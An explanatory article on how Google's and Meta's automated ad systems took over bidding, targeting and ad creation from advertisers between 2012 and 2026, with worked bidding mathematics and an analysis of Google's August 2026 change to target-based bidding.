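# What Automated Advertising Shows About Handing Control to an Optimizer

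## From choosing keywords to stating goals

In automated advertising, an advertiser sets a goal and a budget for its online ads, and the platform's software makes most of the other decisions, such as who sees the ad, on which site or app, in what wording and at what price. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are the two largest sellers of online ads. Between 2012 and 2026, both moved their customers from making these choices by hand to letting the software make them. Some advertisers wanted the change and others fought it, and in many accounts the platform itself switched on the automation.

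Economists would call the advertiser the principal, the party that delegates the work and whose goals it should serve. The advertiser delegates to an optimizer, the platform's automated system, which picks bids, audiences, placements and often the ad itself to make a stated number as large as possible. The optimizer belongs to the company that sells the ads, not to the advertiser.

### How an ad turns into a sale

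A small shop sells teapots from its own website, and somebody types "cast iron teapot" into Google. Before the results page loads, Google runs an auction among the advertisers whose settings make them eligible for that search. Each advertiser has a bid, the most it will pay for one click. Google ranks the ads using the bids and its own estimates of how good each ad is and how likely this person is to click it. The winning ads appear on the page. If the shop's ad is one of them, the shop pays only if the person clicks through to its website, and never more than its bid.

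Most visitors leave without buying. A purchase is a conversion, the industry's term for any action an advertiser counts as a result (for a dentist, it might be a submitted appointment form). Code on the checkout page reports the purchase to Google, and an attribution rule credits it to an ad. That credit doesn't prove the ad caused the purchase, because the buyer may have been planning to come back anyway.

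Meta auctions ad slots in people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Because these people haven't searched for anything, the auction uses predictions about them instead of search words.

Suppose the shop spends $50 in a day on 100 clicks, and the attribution rule credits the ads with four teapots at $60 each. Each conversion costs $12.50, and the $240 of reported sales is 4.8 times the ad spend. Advertisers once used these two figures to judge how a campaign had gone, but now they give them to the optimizer as instructions. A target CPA (cost per acquisition) is the average cost per conversion that the advertiser tells the optimizer to aim for. A target ROAS (return on ad spend) is the ratio of reported conversion value to ad spend that the optimizer should aim for. The shop could enter $12.50 as its target CPA or 4.8 as its target ROAS.

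### The shop's settings in 2010 and in 2026

Around 2010, the shop's owner would have started with a list of keywords, the searches on which the ads should run. Each keyword had a match type, which determined how closely a person's search had to resemble it. Under exact match, "cast iron teapot" covered only that search, not even the plural. Phrase match added longer searches that contained the words, such as "buy cast iron teapot online". Broad match added any search Google judged to be related, which might include one for a Japanese kettle.

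Loose matching wasted money on irrelevant clicks, which the owner could trace in the search terms report, a list of the actual searches on which the ads had run. A shop that bid on "teapot" under phrase match would pay for clicks from students reading about the Teapot Dome scandal of the 1920s. To prevent this, the owner could add "dome" as a negative keyword, which keeps the ads off any search containing that word. The owner also set a bid for each keyword, perhaps 60 cents for "cast iron teapot" and 20 for plain "teapot". They wrote the ads, picked the page each one led to, chose the regions and hours, and decided whether to appear on other websites as well as in Google's results. On Facebook the same owner picked an age range, a town and some interests. Google had offered a tool since 2007 that bid toward a target cost per conversion, but the advertiser had to ask for it and still chose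 the keywords.

In late 2026 the same shop would probably start with Performance Max, a Google campaign type that buys ads across all of Google's surfaces using one goal and one budget. *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the advertiser supplies: a budget, a conversion goal, creative material, and hints about who is likely to buy. Google's systems then choose the surface (Search, Shopping, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and several more), combine a headline with an image or video, and set the bid for each auction. The shop writes three to fifteen headlines, and if it has no video, the system makes one. The shop also chooses whether the system bids for as many conversions as possible or as much conversion value as possible, and can set a target for either.

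The hints look like the old settings but work differently. In 2010, if an owner told Facebook "women, 30 to 60, interested in tea", people outside that group did not see the ad. Today the same entry is a signal, information about likely customers that the optimizer may use or ignore. Rijo reports that Google's documentation describes audience signals as indications, not restrictions on delivery. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Advantage+, Meta's family of automated settings and campaign types, also treats any audience an advertiser enters as a suggestion, with only location and minimum age still acting as hard limits.

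The owner still has some ways to refuse. Google has added negative keywords and other exclusions to Performance Max since its launch, and ordinary Search campaigns with keyword lists still exist. But according to PPC Land, audience research, placement testing and budget allocation used to be most of a media buyer's job, and buyers can no longer use them to steer campaigns under Advantage+. The remaining work is making many ads and measuring their results.

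### The changes in order

- 2012: Google lets exact and phrase keywords match plurals, misspellings and other close variants. Advertisers can refuse at first. Google withdraws that option in 2014 and later stretches exact match to searches with the same meaning.
- About 2016: Google gathers its automated bidding under the name Smart Bidding. The software sets a fresh bid for each auction, using facts such as the person's device, location and time of day, where the owner had set one bid per keyword.
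- 2019: Google promotes Smart Shopping, an automated campaign for retailers and the forerunner of Performance Max. Search Engine Land's *Performance Max reporting for ecommerce* gives this date and calls the product the low point of black-box advertising in Google Ads, at least for online shops, because it took away nearly every control that retailers had relied on.
- April 2021: Apple begins to require that iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites.
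- 2021: Google launches Performance Max after a beta period.
- August 2022: Meta releases Advantage+ shopping campaigns worldwide, five months after it put its existing automated products under the Advantage name.
- May 2025: Google announces AI Max, a set of features that automates search matching, ad text and landing pages inside ordinary Search campaigns. In the same month Meta merges its separate automated shopping and app campaigns into one set-up flow.
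- April 2026: AI Max leaves beta, and Google announces that it will move several older features into it automatically.

The 2026 migration covered only campaigns that already used some automation. *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) lists three groups: campaigns using Dynamic Search Ads, in which Google writes headlines and finds searches from the contents of the advertiser's website; campaigns using automatically created assets, which are extra ad text that Google generates; and campaigns switched entirely to broad match. A teapot shop with only a list of exact-match keywords was not included.

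Google promised settings that would mirror each advertiser's old set-up, but the defaults go further for advertisers that had only allowed Google to write extra ad text. They also get looser search matching unless they turn the feature off.

TechWyse's *Google Ads Sets Mandatory AI Max Migration Dates for Search Campaigns* gives the final schedule. From 3 August 2026, advertisers could no longer create campaigns with the broad match setting or the older text feature, and Google automatically migrated existing ones from 1 to 30 September. Google extended the deadline for Dynamic Search Ads to February 2027.

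### What Apple's change explains

Before April 2021, Meta could often tell that the person who saw a teapot ad on Tuesday was the person who bought the teapot on Thursday, because an identifier on the phone linked the two events. After Apple's change, Meta lost most of those identifiers and had to estimate the missing links statistically. PPC Land argues that this took more data and computing power than any single advertiser had. Meta could pool data from millions of advertisers. On this account, Advantage+ exists because manual targeting had lost the information it depended on.

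Apple's privacy change probably hastened the shift to automation at Meta and made it harder for advertisers to resist, but it did not start the general movement, which was nearly a decade old by then. Meta's automated shopping campaigns arrived sixteen months after Apple's change, though the 2022 brand grouped automated products that Meta already had. Google introduced looser keyword matching, per-auction bidding and Smart Shopping before Apple's change. The change also doesn't explain how little Google showed its customers. AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max* notes that the missing reports in Performance Max had no privacy rationale.

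### Advertisers and money

More than one million advertisers were using Performance Max in the spring of 2025, according to a Google announcement reported by AdExchanger. A shop that tries the product on $10 a day counts the same in that figure as a national retailer, so it doesn't show how much advertisers spend. Ervin said in April 2026 that hundreds of thousands of advertisers were using AI Max.

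Meta (2026) told investors that its "Advantage+ end-to-end solutions" had passed an annual run-rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Meta (2025) had put the figure for its fully automated ad tools at just over $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and PPC Land puts it at roughly $20 billion at the end of 2024.

That series triples in about nine months, but some of the growth may be relabelling, because Meta changed what counts as an automated campaign midway through. Before May 2025, advertisers chose an automated campaign type by name. Since then, a campaign has counted if its budget, audience and placement settings are open enough, and PPC Land notes that a loose enough audience setting can qualify a campaign by default. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the growth comes from this change.

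The later growth is also less dramatic than it looks, because Advantage+ seems to have grown only slightly faster than Meta's ad business as a whole. Its share of Meta's ad revenue was about 30 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and a little under a third nine months later. The later share compares Advantage+'s $75 billion run-rate in the second quarter of 2026 with Meta's ad revenue of $59.4 billion that quarter, or about $238 billion at an annual rate. Both shares are approximate because the Advantage+ run-rates are round thresholds. Meta's ad business has kept growing since then. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026) reports ad revenue of $63.06 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

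### In what sense this is a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event that researchers did not arrange but that sorts people into different conditions much as an experimenter would. The textbook case is the London cholera outbreak of 1854. Two companies piped water to houses in the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. The physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among their customers.

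Automated advertising has some of what made that case useful. The platforms imposed changes on a very large number of principals on known dates. Those principals also had goals they could count. The owner of the teapot shop knows, without relying on Google, how many teapots the shop sold and what each one cost. People who delegate other kinds of work to software often have no such figures for checking the software's report of its own performance.

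There is no comparable group of advertisers who didn't automate, because for most of the period advertisers chose for themselves whether to do so, and those who did were not a random sample. On its 2026 call, Meta gave the example of Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had set up each campaign by hand, then adopted Advantage+ and saw a 13 percent incremental lift in purchases. Meta picked that brand out of all its customers. Advertisers who stay with a product are also a selected group. Search Engine Land notes that Performance Max campaigns with few conversions a month often miss their targets. A small shop with such a campaign may well give up, and its results would then be missing from any later average.

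A forced migration removes the volunteers, but it creates another difficulty by reaching everyone with the affected setting at about the same time. The September 2026 move also led into the holiday season, when teapot sales rise regardless of the software. PPC Land's *Google delays DSA to AI Max automigration to February 2027* quotes Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, who attributed the delay to advertisers' feedback and a wish not to disrupt the busy fourth quarter. The delay accidentally created a rough comparison group, because one set of advertisers moved in September and another will move in February. But the two groups had chosen different features to begin with, and anyone in the later group could switch early.

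Automation also affects the advertisers who don't use it, because all advertisers bid in the same auctions. If half of the teapot sellers hand their bids to software, the other half face different prices. Apple's change damaged measurement as well as targeting, so a fall in the conversions that Meta reported after April 2021 could mean fewer sales, or the same number of sales with fewer traced back to an ad.

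The last gap is in the data. Google and Meta hold the records of every auction, advertisers treat their own accounts as trade secrets, and most published averages come from the companies that sell the product. Outsiders have to rely on experiments some advertisers ran for themselves, court records, the trade press, and what the platforms choose to tell investors.

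## How an automated campaign decides what to buy

The teapot shop sets its goal and budget once. Smart Bidding then sets a bid for each auction, a process Google calls auction-time bidding. Google's *Smart Bidding* lists four versions: target CPA, target ROAS, and two that have no target and maximize either conversions or conversion value.

### One search from start to finish

When somebody searches Google for "cast iron teapot", Google first finds the ads that could run. Some advertisers have a matching keyword, and for others, Google's software has connected the search with the contents of their websites. The teapot shop may have eligible ads in more than one campaign. If it runs an ordinary Search campaign with "cast iron teapot" as an exact match keyword, that campaign normally takes priority over its Performance Max campaign, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*.

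Meta has more ads to sort through at this stage, with no search words to narrow the field. PPC Land describes two systems that do the sorting. Andromeda, which Meta unveiled in December 2024, cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to thousands while the page loads. A model named GEM then ranks the remaining ads.

Google's optimizer next estimates how likely this person is to buy a teapot after clicking. According to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, it considers the person's device, location and browser, the time of day, and whether the person is on a remarketing list (usually people who have visited the shop's site before). It also uses the results of earlier searches. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that the models learn from what people typed, not from the keyword that matched it, and that they do so across the advertiser's whole account. A new keyword can therefore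 start with months of history. The optimizer then turns its estimate into a bid.

Before the auction, Google's AI Max drafts text from the shop's web pages, combines the pieces into an ad and enters it as a candidate, according to Google's answers to advertisers' questions. If AI Max and Performance Max both produce a candidate for the same shop, Google uses the one with the higher Ad Rank, the score that orders ads in its auctions.

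If the person clicks and buys, the checkout page reports the sale to Google, which adds it to the "Conversions" column of the shop's account. The bidding models learn from that column, and the advertiser chooses which actions it counts. A shop that counts newsletter sign-ups along with sales will train the optimizer to find people who sign up for newsletters.

### Why one multiplier is enough

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, sets out the mathematics of automated bidding. Neither Google nor Meta publishes its bidding code, so the survey explains the logic of these systems but not their exact workings.

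For each auction, let v be the predicted conversion value, which is the chance of a sale times what the sale brings in. Let p be the price at which the ad would win. The advertiser has a budget B and a target ROAS of R. Adding up v and p over the auctions that it wins, the optimizer has to

maximize Σv, subject to Σp ≤ B and Σv ≥ R × Σp.

Under a target CPA, every conversion counts as 1, so v is the chance of a conversion. The target limits the average cost per conversion.

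Cost affects the optimizer's decisions only through two limits, the budget and the target. The optimizer keeps buying clicks as long as both limits permit, even if the last few lose the shop money, whereas an economist would expect the shop to maximize value minus cost.

Suppose at first that the budget is the only constraint and the optimizer knows every price in advance. It would sort the day's auctions by predicted value per dollar and buy from the top of the list until the money ran out. If the last purchase returns $5 of predicted value per dollar, the optimizer has bought every auction with a price of at most v/5, where v is that auction's predicted value.

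In practice the optimizer doesn't have the prices, but it doesn't need them if the auction is truthful, which means that a bid determines whether the ad wins but not how much it pays. The simplest case is a single ad slot whose winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. If the optimizer bids v/5 in every auction, it wins those that cost less than v/5 and loses the rest, so it makes the same purchases as it would from the sorted list. The best bid is the predicted value times a multiplier, here 0.2, so the optimizer only has to find one number instead of making thousands of separate choices.

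The target adds a step. A purchase with predicted value v entitles the campaign to spend v/R, and it actually spends p, so it changes the room left under the target by v/R − p. Let a be the value of one more dollar of budget, and t the value of one more dollar of room under the target. The purchase is worth making if

v + t(v/R − p) − a × p ≥ 0,

which rearranges to

p ≤ v × (1 + t/R) / (a + t).

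The right-hand side is the bid, which is still predicted value times a multiplier that is the same for every auction. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that, with the correct a and t, these bids win the same auctions a buyer with perfect foresight would choose, again if the auction is truthful.

When only the target limits the bids, a is zero and the multiplier becomes 1/R + 1/t. That is more than 1/R, so the optimizer will pay more for some conversions than the target would allow if it applied to each one. Cheap conversions lower the average cost, which lets the optimizer buy expensive ones and still meet the target. Google tells advertisers to expect this, since a target CPA applies only to the average.

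The single multiplier also explains why Google wants advertisers to merge their campaigns. Two campaigns with separate budgets end up with separate multipliers, so one may miss a good click while the other pays more for a worse one. Google warns that when advertisers split up their traffic, each campaign is optimized for the target separately and the marginal cost per conversion rises.

### Three auctions

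Suppose the shop sells its teapot for $60 and enters a target ROAS of 4.8. Three searches come in.

| Search | Chance of a sale | Predicted value | Price to win | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "buy cast iron teapot", by a past visitor | 10% | $6.00 | $1.00 | 6.0 |
| "cast iron teapot" | 5% | $3.00 | $0.75 | 4.0 |
| "teapot" | 1% | $0.60 | $0.30 | 2.0 |

The obvious rule is to divide each predicted value by 4.8, which gives bids of $1.25, 62.5 cents and 12.5 cents. With these bids, the shop wins only the past visitor's click, which has a predicted value of $6.00.

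The shop can do better by also buying "cast iron teapot", which brings the total to $9.00 of value for $1.75, a return of 5.1. That is still above the target, although the extra click returns only 4.0. Adding "teapot" would bring the total to $9.60 for $2.05, a return of 4.7, which is below the target. So the shop should win only the two more specific searches, which it can do with any multiplier between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.3, the bids are $1.80, 90 cents and 18 cents.

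Now suppose the shop has only $1.00 to spend on these searches, so the multiplier has to fall. At 0.2, the bids are $1.20, 60 cents and 12 cents, and the shop wins the past visitor's click, which spends the whole dollar.

With a budget of $1.50, the best purchase is the past visitor's click plus the click for "teapot", but no single multiplier wins only those two, because any multiplier high enough to win "teapot" also wins "cast iron teapot". This problem matters only because the example has three auctions. A campaign that enters thousands a day, each costing a tiny part of the budget, loses almost nothing from it.

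### Pacing

The correct multiplier depends on future searches and on what rivals will bid for them. The optimizer therefore starts with an estimate from past data and corrects it as it spends the budget, a process engineers call pacing.

Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple method that Balseiro and Gur published in 2019 for an advertiser who wants to maximize value minus cost within a budget. The bid is v/(1 + a), and after each auction the software updates a:

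new a = old a + step × (amount just spent − B/m), but never below zero.

Here m is the number of auctions the campaign expects, so B/m is what it would spend per auction if it spread the money evenly. The step is small, roughly 1/√m.

Suppose a shop has a $50 budget for 1,000 auctions, which allows 5 cents per auction, and the step is about 0.03. If the shop wins a click for $1.00, it is 95 cents over the allowance for that auction, so *a* rises by nearly 0.03 and later bids are slightly lower. Each auction it loses leaves it 5 cents under and lowers *a* by 0.0015, so it takes 19 losses in a row to offset that win.

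Balseiro and Gur proved that this works well in a stable market, where each auction is a random draw from the same pool. The total shortfall relative to a buyer who knew everything in advance grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions lead to about twice the shortfall. This guarantee doesn't hold if the market can change arbitrarily. Pacing sometimes fails in practice. PPC Land records that on 23 April 2024, thousands of Meta ad accounts spent their daily budgets within hours.

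The multiplier rule also fails in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, because the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of value. Google moved its ad exchange, a marketplace for ad space on other companies' sites, to first-price auctions in 2019. In theory, a campaign short of budget should buy only the cheapest conversions and so beat its target. But Rijo reports that a change Google introduced on 17 August 2026 pushes such campaigns toward their stated target instead.

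### What the shop controls in Performance Max

An ordinary Search campaign holds ad groups, and each ad group holds keywords and ads. Performance Max has none of these. The shop instead creates asset groups, each a themed set of headlines, descriptions, images, videos and web addresses that Google recombines for each placement. The teapot shop might make one for cast iron and another for porcelain. Rijo says a campaign can have one to 100 asset groups. A retailer doesn't have to write the ads, since Google can generate them from the product list the retailer has uploaded to Merchant Center, Google's catalogue service.

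The shop can attach signals to an asset group. A signal can be an audience, such as a list of past customers, or a search theme, which is a phrase that customers might type. Google accepts up to 50 search themes per asset group. All signals are optional in a standard campaign, according to Google's *Asset Group Signals*.

Performance Max can bid only for conversions or conversion value. Google's *Create a Performance Max Campaign* also rules out portfolio strategies, which in other campaign types can apply one target to several campaigns. Google lets advertisers with a target CPA set a maximum bid only through a portfolio strategy, so a Performance Max advertiser using that target can't cap what it pays for a click and has to lower the target or the budget instead.

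The remaining controls are mostly switches for automated creative work, and Google sets most of them to "on":

- **Text:** Google writes extra headlines and descriptions. Google's *AssetAutomationType* gives the default as on for Performance Max and off for Search campaigns.
- **Landing pages:** Google can send people to a different page of the shop's site from the one the shop chose, and writes a headline to suit. This is on by default if the campaign covers all of the shop's products, and off if the shop has filtered them.
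- **Image and video changes:** Google crops and retouches images and makes vertical and shorter versions of videos. Google has both on by default.
- **Image extraction:** Google takes pictures from the landing page and uses them in ads. Southern (2026), in *Google To Turn On PMax Image Extraction By Default Starting Dec. 4*, reports that new campaigns now start with this on even if the advertiser has turned it off for the whole account. Advertisers can still opt out.

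### How one setting ends Advantage+ status

For a campaign to count as Advantage+, three settings must all be automated, according to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*:

- **Budget:** the advertiser sets one budget for the whole campaign, and Meta divides it among the ad sets (groups of ads that share an audience and placements).
- **Audience:** at least one ad set gives Meta freedom to look beyond the audience that the advertiser described.
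- **Placements:** no ad set picks or excludes particular places for the ads to appear.

If any of the three is missing, Meta's software marks the campaign as disabled. The rules are stricter for placements than for audiences. If the shop runs ten ad sets and excludes Messenger from one of them, the whole campaign loses its status. The shop could restrict the audience in nine of the ten and keep the status. It could also keep the status if it excluded Messenger for the entire account instead.

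Losing the status doesn't return the campaign to manual control. In Meta's example of a disabled campaign, only the budget setting is off, while audience and placement automation keep running. But the label isn't neutral, since Meta's *Version 23.0* (2025) describes it as showing whether a campaign has reached "an optimal level of automation". Meta also encourages owners of older automated campaigns to adopt the new structure. Patel's *Upcoming ASC and AAC MAPI deprecation, Migration Options to Advantage+* (2025) explains that if owners of eligible campaigns edit anything in Meta's ad manager, even a campaign's name, they see a prompt to adopt the campaign-wide budget.

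### What AI Max changes in a Search campaign

AI Max leaves the shop's keywords and ad groups in place. Google turns on all three AI Max features for advertisers who use the Google Ads website. Those who manage campaigns through their own software get only the search matching unless they ask for more, according to Google's developer guide.

Search matching uses the shop's keywords, ads and web pages to find searches that its keywords don't cover. A shop with the keyword "cast iron teapot" might appear when somebody types "tetsubin", the Japanese word for a cast iron kettle. Negative keywords still apply, and the shop can turn the matching off for a single ad group. But the matching doesn't work if the shop sets its bids manually, so an owner who wants matching has to hand over bidding as well.

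The second feature writes ad text. The owner can delete a generated headline but can't edit it. For each campaign, they can also ban up to 25 terms and write up to 40 instructions in advance. Grover (2026), in *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally*, gives "don't imply our products are cheap" as an example of an instruction.

AI Max can also choose the landing page. To use this feature, an advertiser must also let AI Max generate text, so that the ad fits the page it leads to. The feature can override pinning, an older control that lets an advertiser fix a headline in a set position. A lender might pin a legal notice, for example, to make sure it always appears. Google may drop the pinned text if it finds a page it considers more relevant, and it tells advertisers who need pinning to leave the feature off.

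### What the platform knows and the advertiser doesn't

An owner who bids by hand might set a bid of 60 cents for "cast iron teapot" on Monday and leave it there all week. That bid is the same for a past visitor who is ready to buy and a student looking for a picture, so it is too low for the visitor and too high for the student.

Google has long let advertisers adjust their manual bids by device or location, but its *About Smart Bidding* notes that some signals and combinations of signals are available only to Smart Bidding, Google's automated bidding system. These signals describe one person at the moment of one auction. Better software wouldn't give advertisers access to them, because Google doesn't share them.

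Google and Meta also have far more data to learn from. A shop with four sales a day can't work out how phone users on Sunday evenings differ from laptop users on Monday mornings. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the models that predict an ad's value can learn from many advertisers over long periods. More than 80 percent of Google's advertisers were using automated bidding, according to a 2021 edition of the company's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

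So the platform can bid better than the advertiser, but for the same reason the advertiser can't easily check whether it does. To judge a single 90-cent bid, the owner would need the predicted chance of a sale and the multiplier at that moment, and Google reports neither. It does show the average cost per conversion beside the average target. It also offers a list of "top signals", which Shah introduced for Google in *Gain more insight into your bid strategy with top signals*. The list might show that people in Los Angeles are more likely to buy at weekends, but not why the platform made any particular bid.

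The search terms report lists actual searches, but a US court found in August 2024 that advertisers now receive less information in it. Israel quotes the court's opinion in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*.

Bad predictions are slow to show up in sales figures. Suppose the optimizer predicts a 3 percent chance of a sale when the true chance is 2 percent. If the ad gets 100 clicks in a day, it will produce roughly two sales instead of three, a difference that random variation alone could explain. Google advises advertisers to judge results over at least 30 conversions. By then the multiplier has changed many times, and the average combines the results of good and bad bids.

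If every prediction is 50 percent too high, the error hardly matters. The campaign overspends at first, but pacing then cuts the multiplier by a third, which returns the bids to the right level. Uneven errors do more damage. If predictions are too high only for phone users, the campaign buys too many phone clicks and too few laptop clicks, and it can still hit a $12.50 target on average. The owner could catch that mistake by comparing results by device, but couldn't catch an error that follows a signal Google doesn't report this way.

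## What a target tells the optimizer

One shop owner may enter a target CPA of $10 because the shop can't afford to pay more than that for a sale. Another may enter it because the shop paid about $10 last year, and a third may have guessed while setting up the campaign and never looked at it again. The optimizer gets the same number from all three. On 17 August 2026, Google changed what its optimizer does with that number, and advertisers have been arguing about the change since Google announced it in June.

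### The change of 17 August 2026

The change applies to campaigns that have a target but run out of money before their average cost reaches it. Google labels them "limited by budget". They used to beat their targets because an optimizer that is short of money buys only the cheapest conversions. Vallaeys shows in *Google Is Making Smart Bidding More Obedient* that the target then dropped out of the bidding formula, so it made no difference whether the owner entered $10 or $15.

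Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a target CPA (cost per action) of $10 that has been paying $5. After 17 August, its average CPA moves toward $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

Google told advertisers in *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* that the change would not directly increase their spending. That is correct. A shop with a daily budget of $1,000 spends the same amount whether each sale costs $5 or $10, but it gets 200 sales at $5 and only 100 at $10.

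In a June notice to software developers, Google (2026) described the old behaviour as "maximizing volume by internally lowering bids when budgets become constrained". Under that rule, the target was an upper limit on a campaign's average cost. Google now aims to hit the target. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Makes Changes To Bidding For Campaigns Limited By Budget* (2026) quotes Google's Ginny Marvin, who wrote that the system keeps the average "equal to your target".

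Google says it made the change because the old behaviour made budgets hard to plan. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* gives an example from Aaron Levy, who commented on the announcement. A campaign with a $12 target is paying $8 per conversion. If the advertiser doubles the budget, the cost might jump to $16 instead of settling near $12. Levy expected the new system to keep the cost near the target as the budget grows.

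From 6 July, Google offered a Bid Target Adjustment Tool that showed each affected campaign's recent results and a suggested new target. In the $10 example, the advertiser could accept $5, enter another number such as $7, or leave the target alone. They could also raise the budget or switch to a strategy with no target. The tool gave no suggested target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions. Google didn't change any targets itself, so an advertiser who ignored the notices got the more expensive result. Google could have kept most results steady by resetting each affected target to the campaign's recent average.

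Kirk Williams, one of the critics Search Engine Journal quotes, asked whether Google was building the system to "literally choose to be dumber when limited by budget". Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), a company that manages Google ads for retailers, replied that the optimizer had been too cautious, keeping to the safest auctions and skipping others that would still have met the target. His description is fair, but a shop that can't increase its budget has to give up cheap sales to pay for the ones the optimizer used to skip.

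### The first results

The best evidence so far comes from smec's own data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* that the median budget-limited campaign went from beating its target ROAS by about 20 percent to roughly matching it within three weeks. On a fixed budget, that is a loss of about a sixth of the reported sales value. The shop in Google's example loses much more, half its sales, but the drop smec measured came faster than the gradual adjustment Google had promised.

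*Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces a chart by Ryan in which budget-limited campaigns also pay more per click after the change. Ryan attributes this to those campaigns no longer holding their bids down, which freed cheap clicks for advertisers who weren't short of budget. If so, those advertisers gained part of what the budget-limited campaigns lost. Google also gains, because it collects the same money from the budget-limited campaigns for fewer clicks and can sell the freed clicks to others.

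Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) reports less clear-cut results. The agency compared the week of 17–23 August with the average of the previous three weeks. In its clients' Search campaigns, the price of a click rose 4 percent, the share of clicks that led to a conversion fell 15 percent, and the cost per conversion rose 21 percent. Budget-limited campaigns paid more for fewer clicks, as in Ryan's data. But campaigns not limited by budget also paid more per conversion, although Google had said their bidding wouldn't change. Their clicks were cheaper but led to fewer sales.

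One week is too short to settle much. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* that Google didn't complete the rollout until 27 August. Many people buy days after they click, so an analysis published on 28 August would have missed some of that week's sales and made the week look worse than earlier ones.

Vallaeys suggests using campaigns that aren't short of budget as a comparison group, but the two groups bid in the same auctions, so a change in one group's bids also affects the other, as Amsive's figures show. Waiting for more data is also a problem, because the first AI Max migrations and the removal of a language setting followed in September, according to PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026).

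### Average cost and marginal cost

A campaign that meets its target exactly can still lose money on many of its sales. The target limits the average cost of a sale, but the owner's profit depends on the marginal cost, which is what one more sale costs.

Suppose each sale is worth $12 to the shop before advertising costs, and *n* sales in a day cost 0.05 × n² dollars in ads. The first few sales are cheap because they come from people who were searching for exactly this teapot. Later ones cost more because the shop has to outbid more rivals for less interested people. The average cost per sale is 0.05 × n dollars, and the marginal cost is 0.1 × n dollars, twice the average.

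With a $10 target and enough budget, the optimizer buys 200 sales for $2,000. They are worth $2,400, so the shop makes $400. But the last sale costs about $20 and brings in $12. The shop should stop at 120 sales, when the marginal cost reaches $12. Those sales cost $720, or $6 each, and leave a profit of $720. The other 80 cost $1,280 and bring in $960, so they lose $320.

An owner looking at the account would see 200 sales at an average of $10 each. Every sale would appear to earn $2, and the owner couldn't tell from the average that the last 80 lost money.

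To find the marginal cost, the owner has to compare two targets. At $6 the shop gets 120 sales for $720, and at $7 it gets 140 for $980. The extra 20 sales cost $260, or $13 each, so the higher target isn't worth it even though $7 is far below $12. *Google Ads Budget Or Bidding Targets For Search Campaigns Experiment* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a Google beta feature that runs this kind of test, trying different budgets and targets to find the best level of spending. The most profitable level still depends on what a sale is worth to the shop, and the owner has to supply that figure.

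The best target depends on the shape of the cost curve. With this curve, it is always half of what a sale is worth, even if every click doubles in price. If costs rose more steeply with volume, the best target would be lower. A rule of thumb such as "bid up to break-even" gives a target of $12 here, which would buy 240 sales for no profit.

### A loose target with a tight budget

Before August, the owner could reach the best result without working any of this out. With a budget of $720 and any target of $6 or more, the owner got the cheapest 120 sales. Jack Carr, another critic of the change, called the budget an efficiency lever. Search Engine Journal notes that the gap between target and result was intentional for some accounts.

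If the owner keeps the $720 budget and the $10 target, and the new optimizer holds the average cost per sale at exactly $10, the shop gets 72 sales and makes $144. Google hasn't published how its system does this, but a simple way would be to bid as high as it would with an unlimited budget and skip some auctions. The shop would then buy 36 percent of the $2,000 mix, including the same share of the sales that lose money.

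Google's promise of predictability holds in this example. If the owner doubles the budget to $1,440, sales double from 72 to 144. Under the old system, sales would have risen from 120 to about 170, which might well have disappointed an owner who expected 240. But the old system produced more sales at every budget below $2,000.

The owner can respond by entering $6, as Google advises, or by dropping the target and choosing Maximize conversions, which spends the whole budget to get as many sales as it can. Neither fully replaces the old combination. The table shows the shop's daily profit, with sales in brackets, on a fixed budget of $720 for a normal day, a day when the same sales cost a quarter as much, and a day when they cost four times as much.

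| Setting | Cheap day | Normal day | Expensive day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 target, before August | $2,160 (240) | $720 (120) | $100 (50) |
| $10 target, after August | $144 (72) | $144 (72) | $100 (50) |
| $6 target, after August | $720 (120) | $720 (120) | $180 (30) |
| Maximize conversions | $2,160 (240) | $720 (120) | $0 (60) |

Under the old system, the budget limited spending on cheap and normal days, and the target kept the shop from overpaying on expensive ones. Vallaeys calls this a "dual control" and thinks advertisers have lost something useful, even if Google never intended to provide it. A $6 target does better on expensive days, but on cheap days the optimizer pays more than it needs to in order to bring the average up to $6.

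The case for Google's approach is much stronger if the owner can let spending vary. With a $6 target and no effective budget limit, the shop would buy 480 sales on the cheap day and make $2,880, more than in any row of the table. A shop with limited cash or stock can't do that. In Smarter Ecommerce's *The 2026 Q4 Playbook*, Ryan called the change a stick: "your performance will not be as good if you stay capped."

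Google's change does not affect bidding in app campaigns, some video campaigns, or campaigns with a single total budget for a fixed period instead of a daily budget.

### When it pays to enter a false number

Economists call a system incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth. The single-slot auction from the last section, called a second-price auction, has this property for bidders who care about value minus price. Bidding more than the item is worth to them can only make them win it at a loss, and bidding less can only make them miss a bargain. Researchers have studied whether anything similar holds when people report targets and budgets to software that bids for them.

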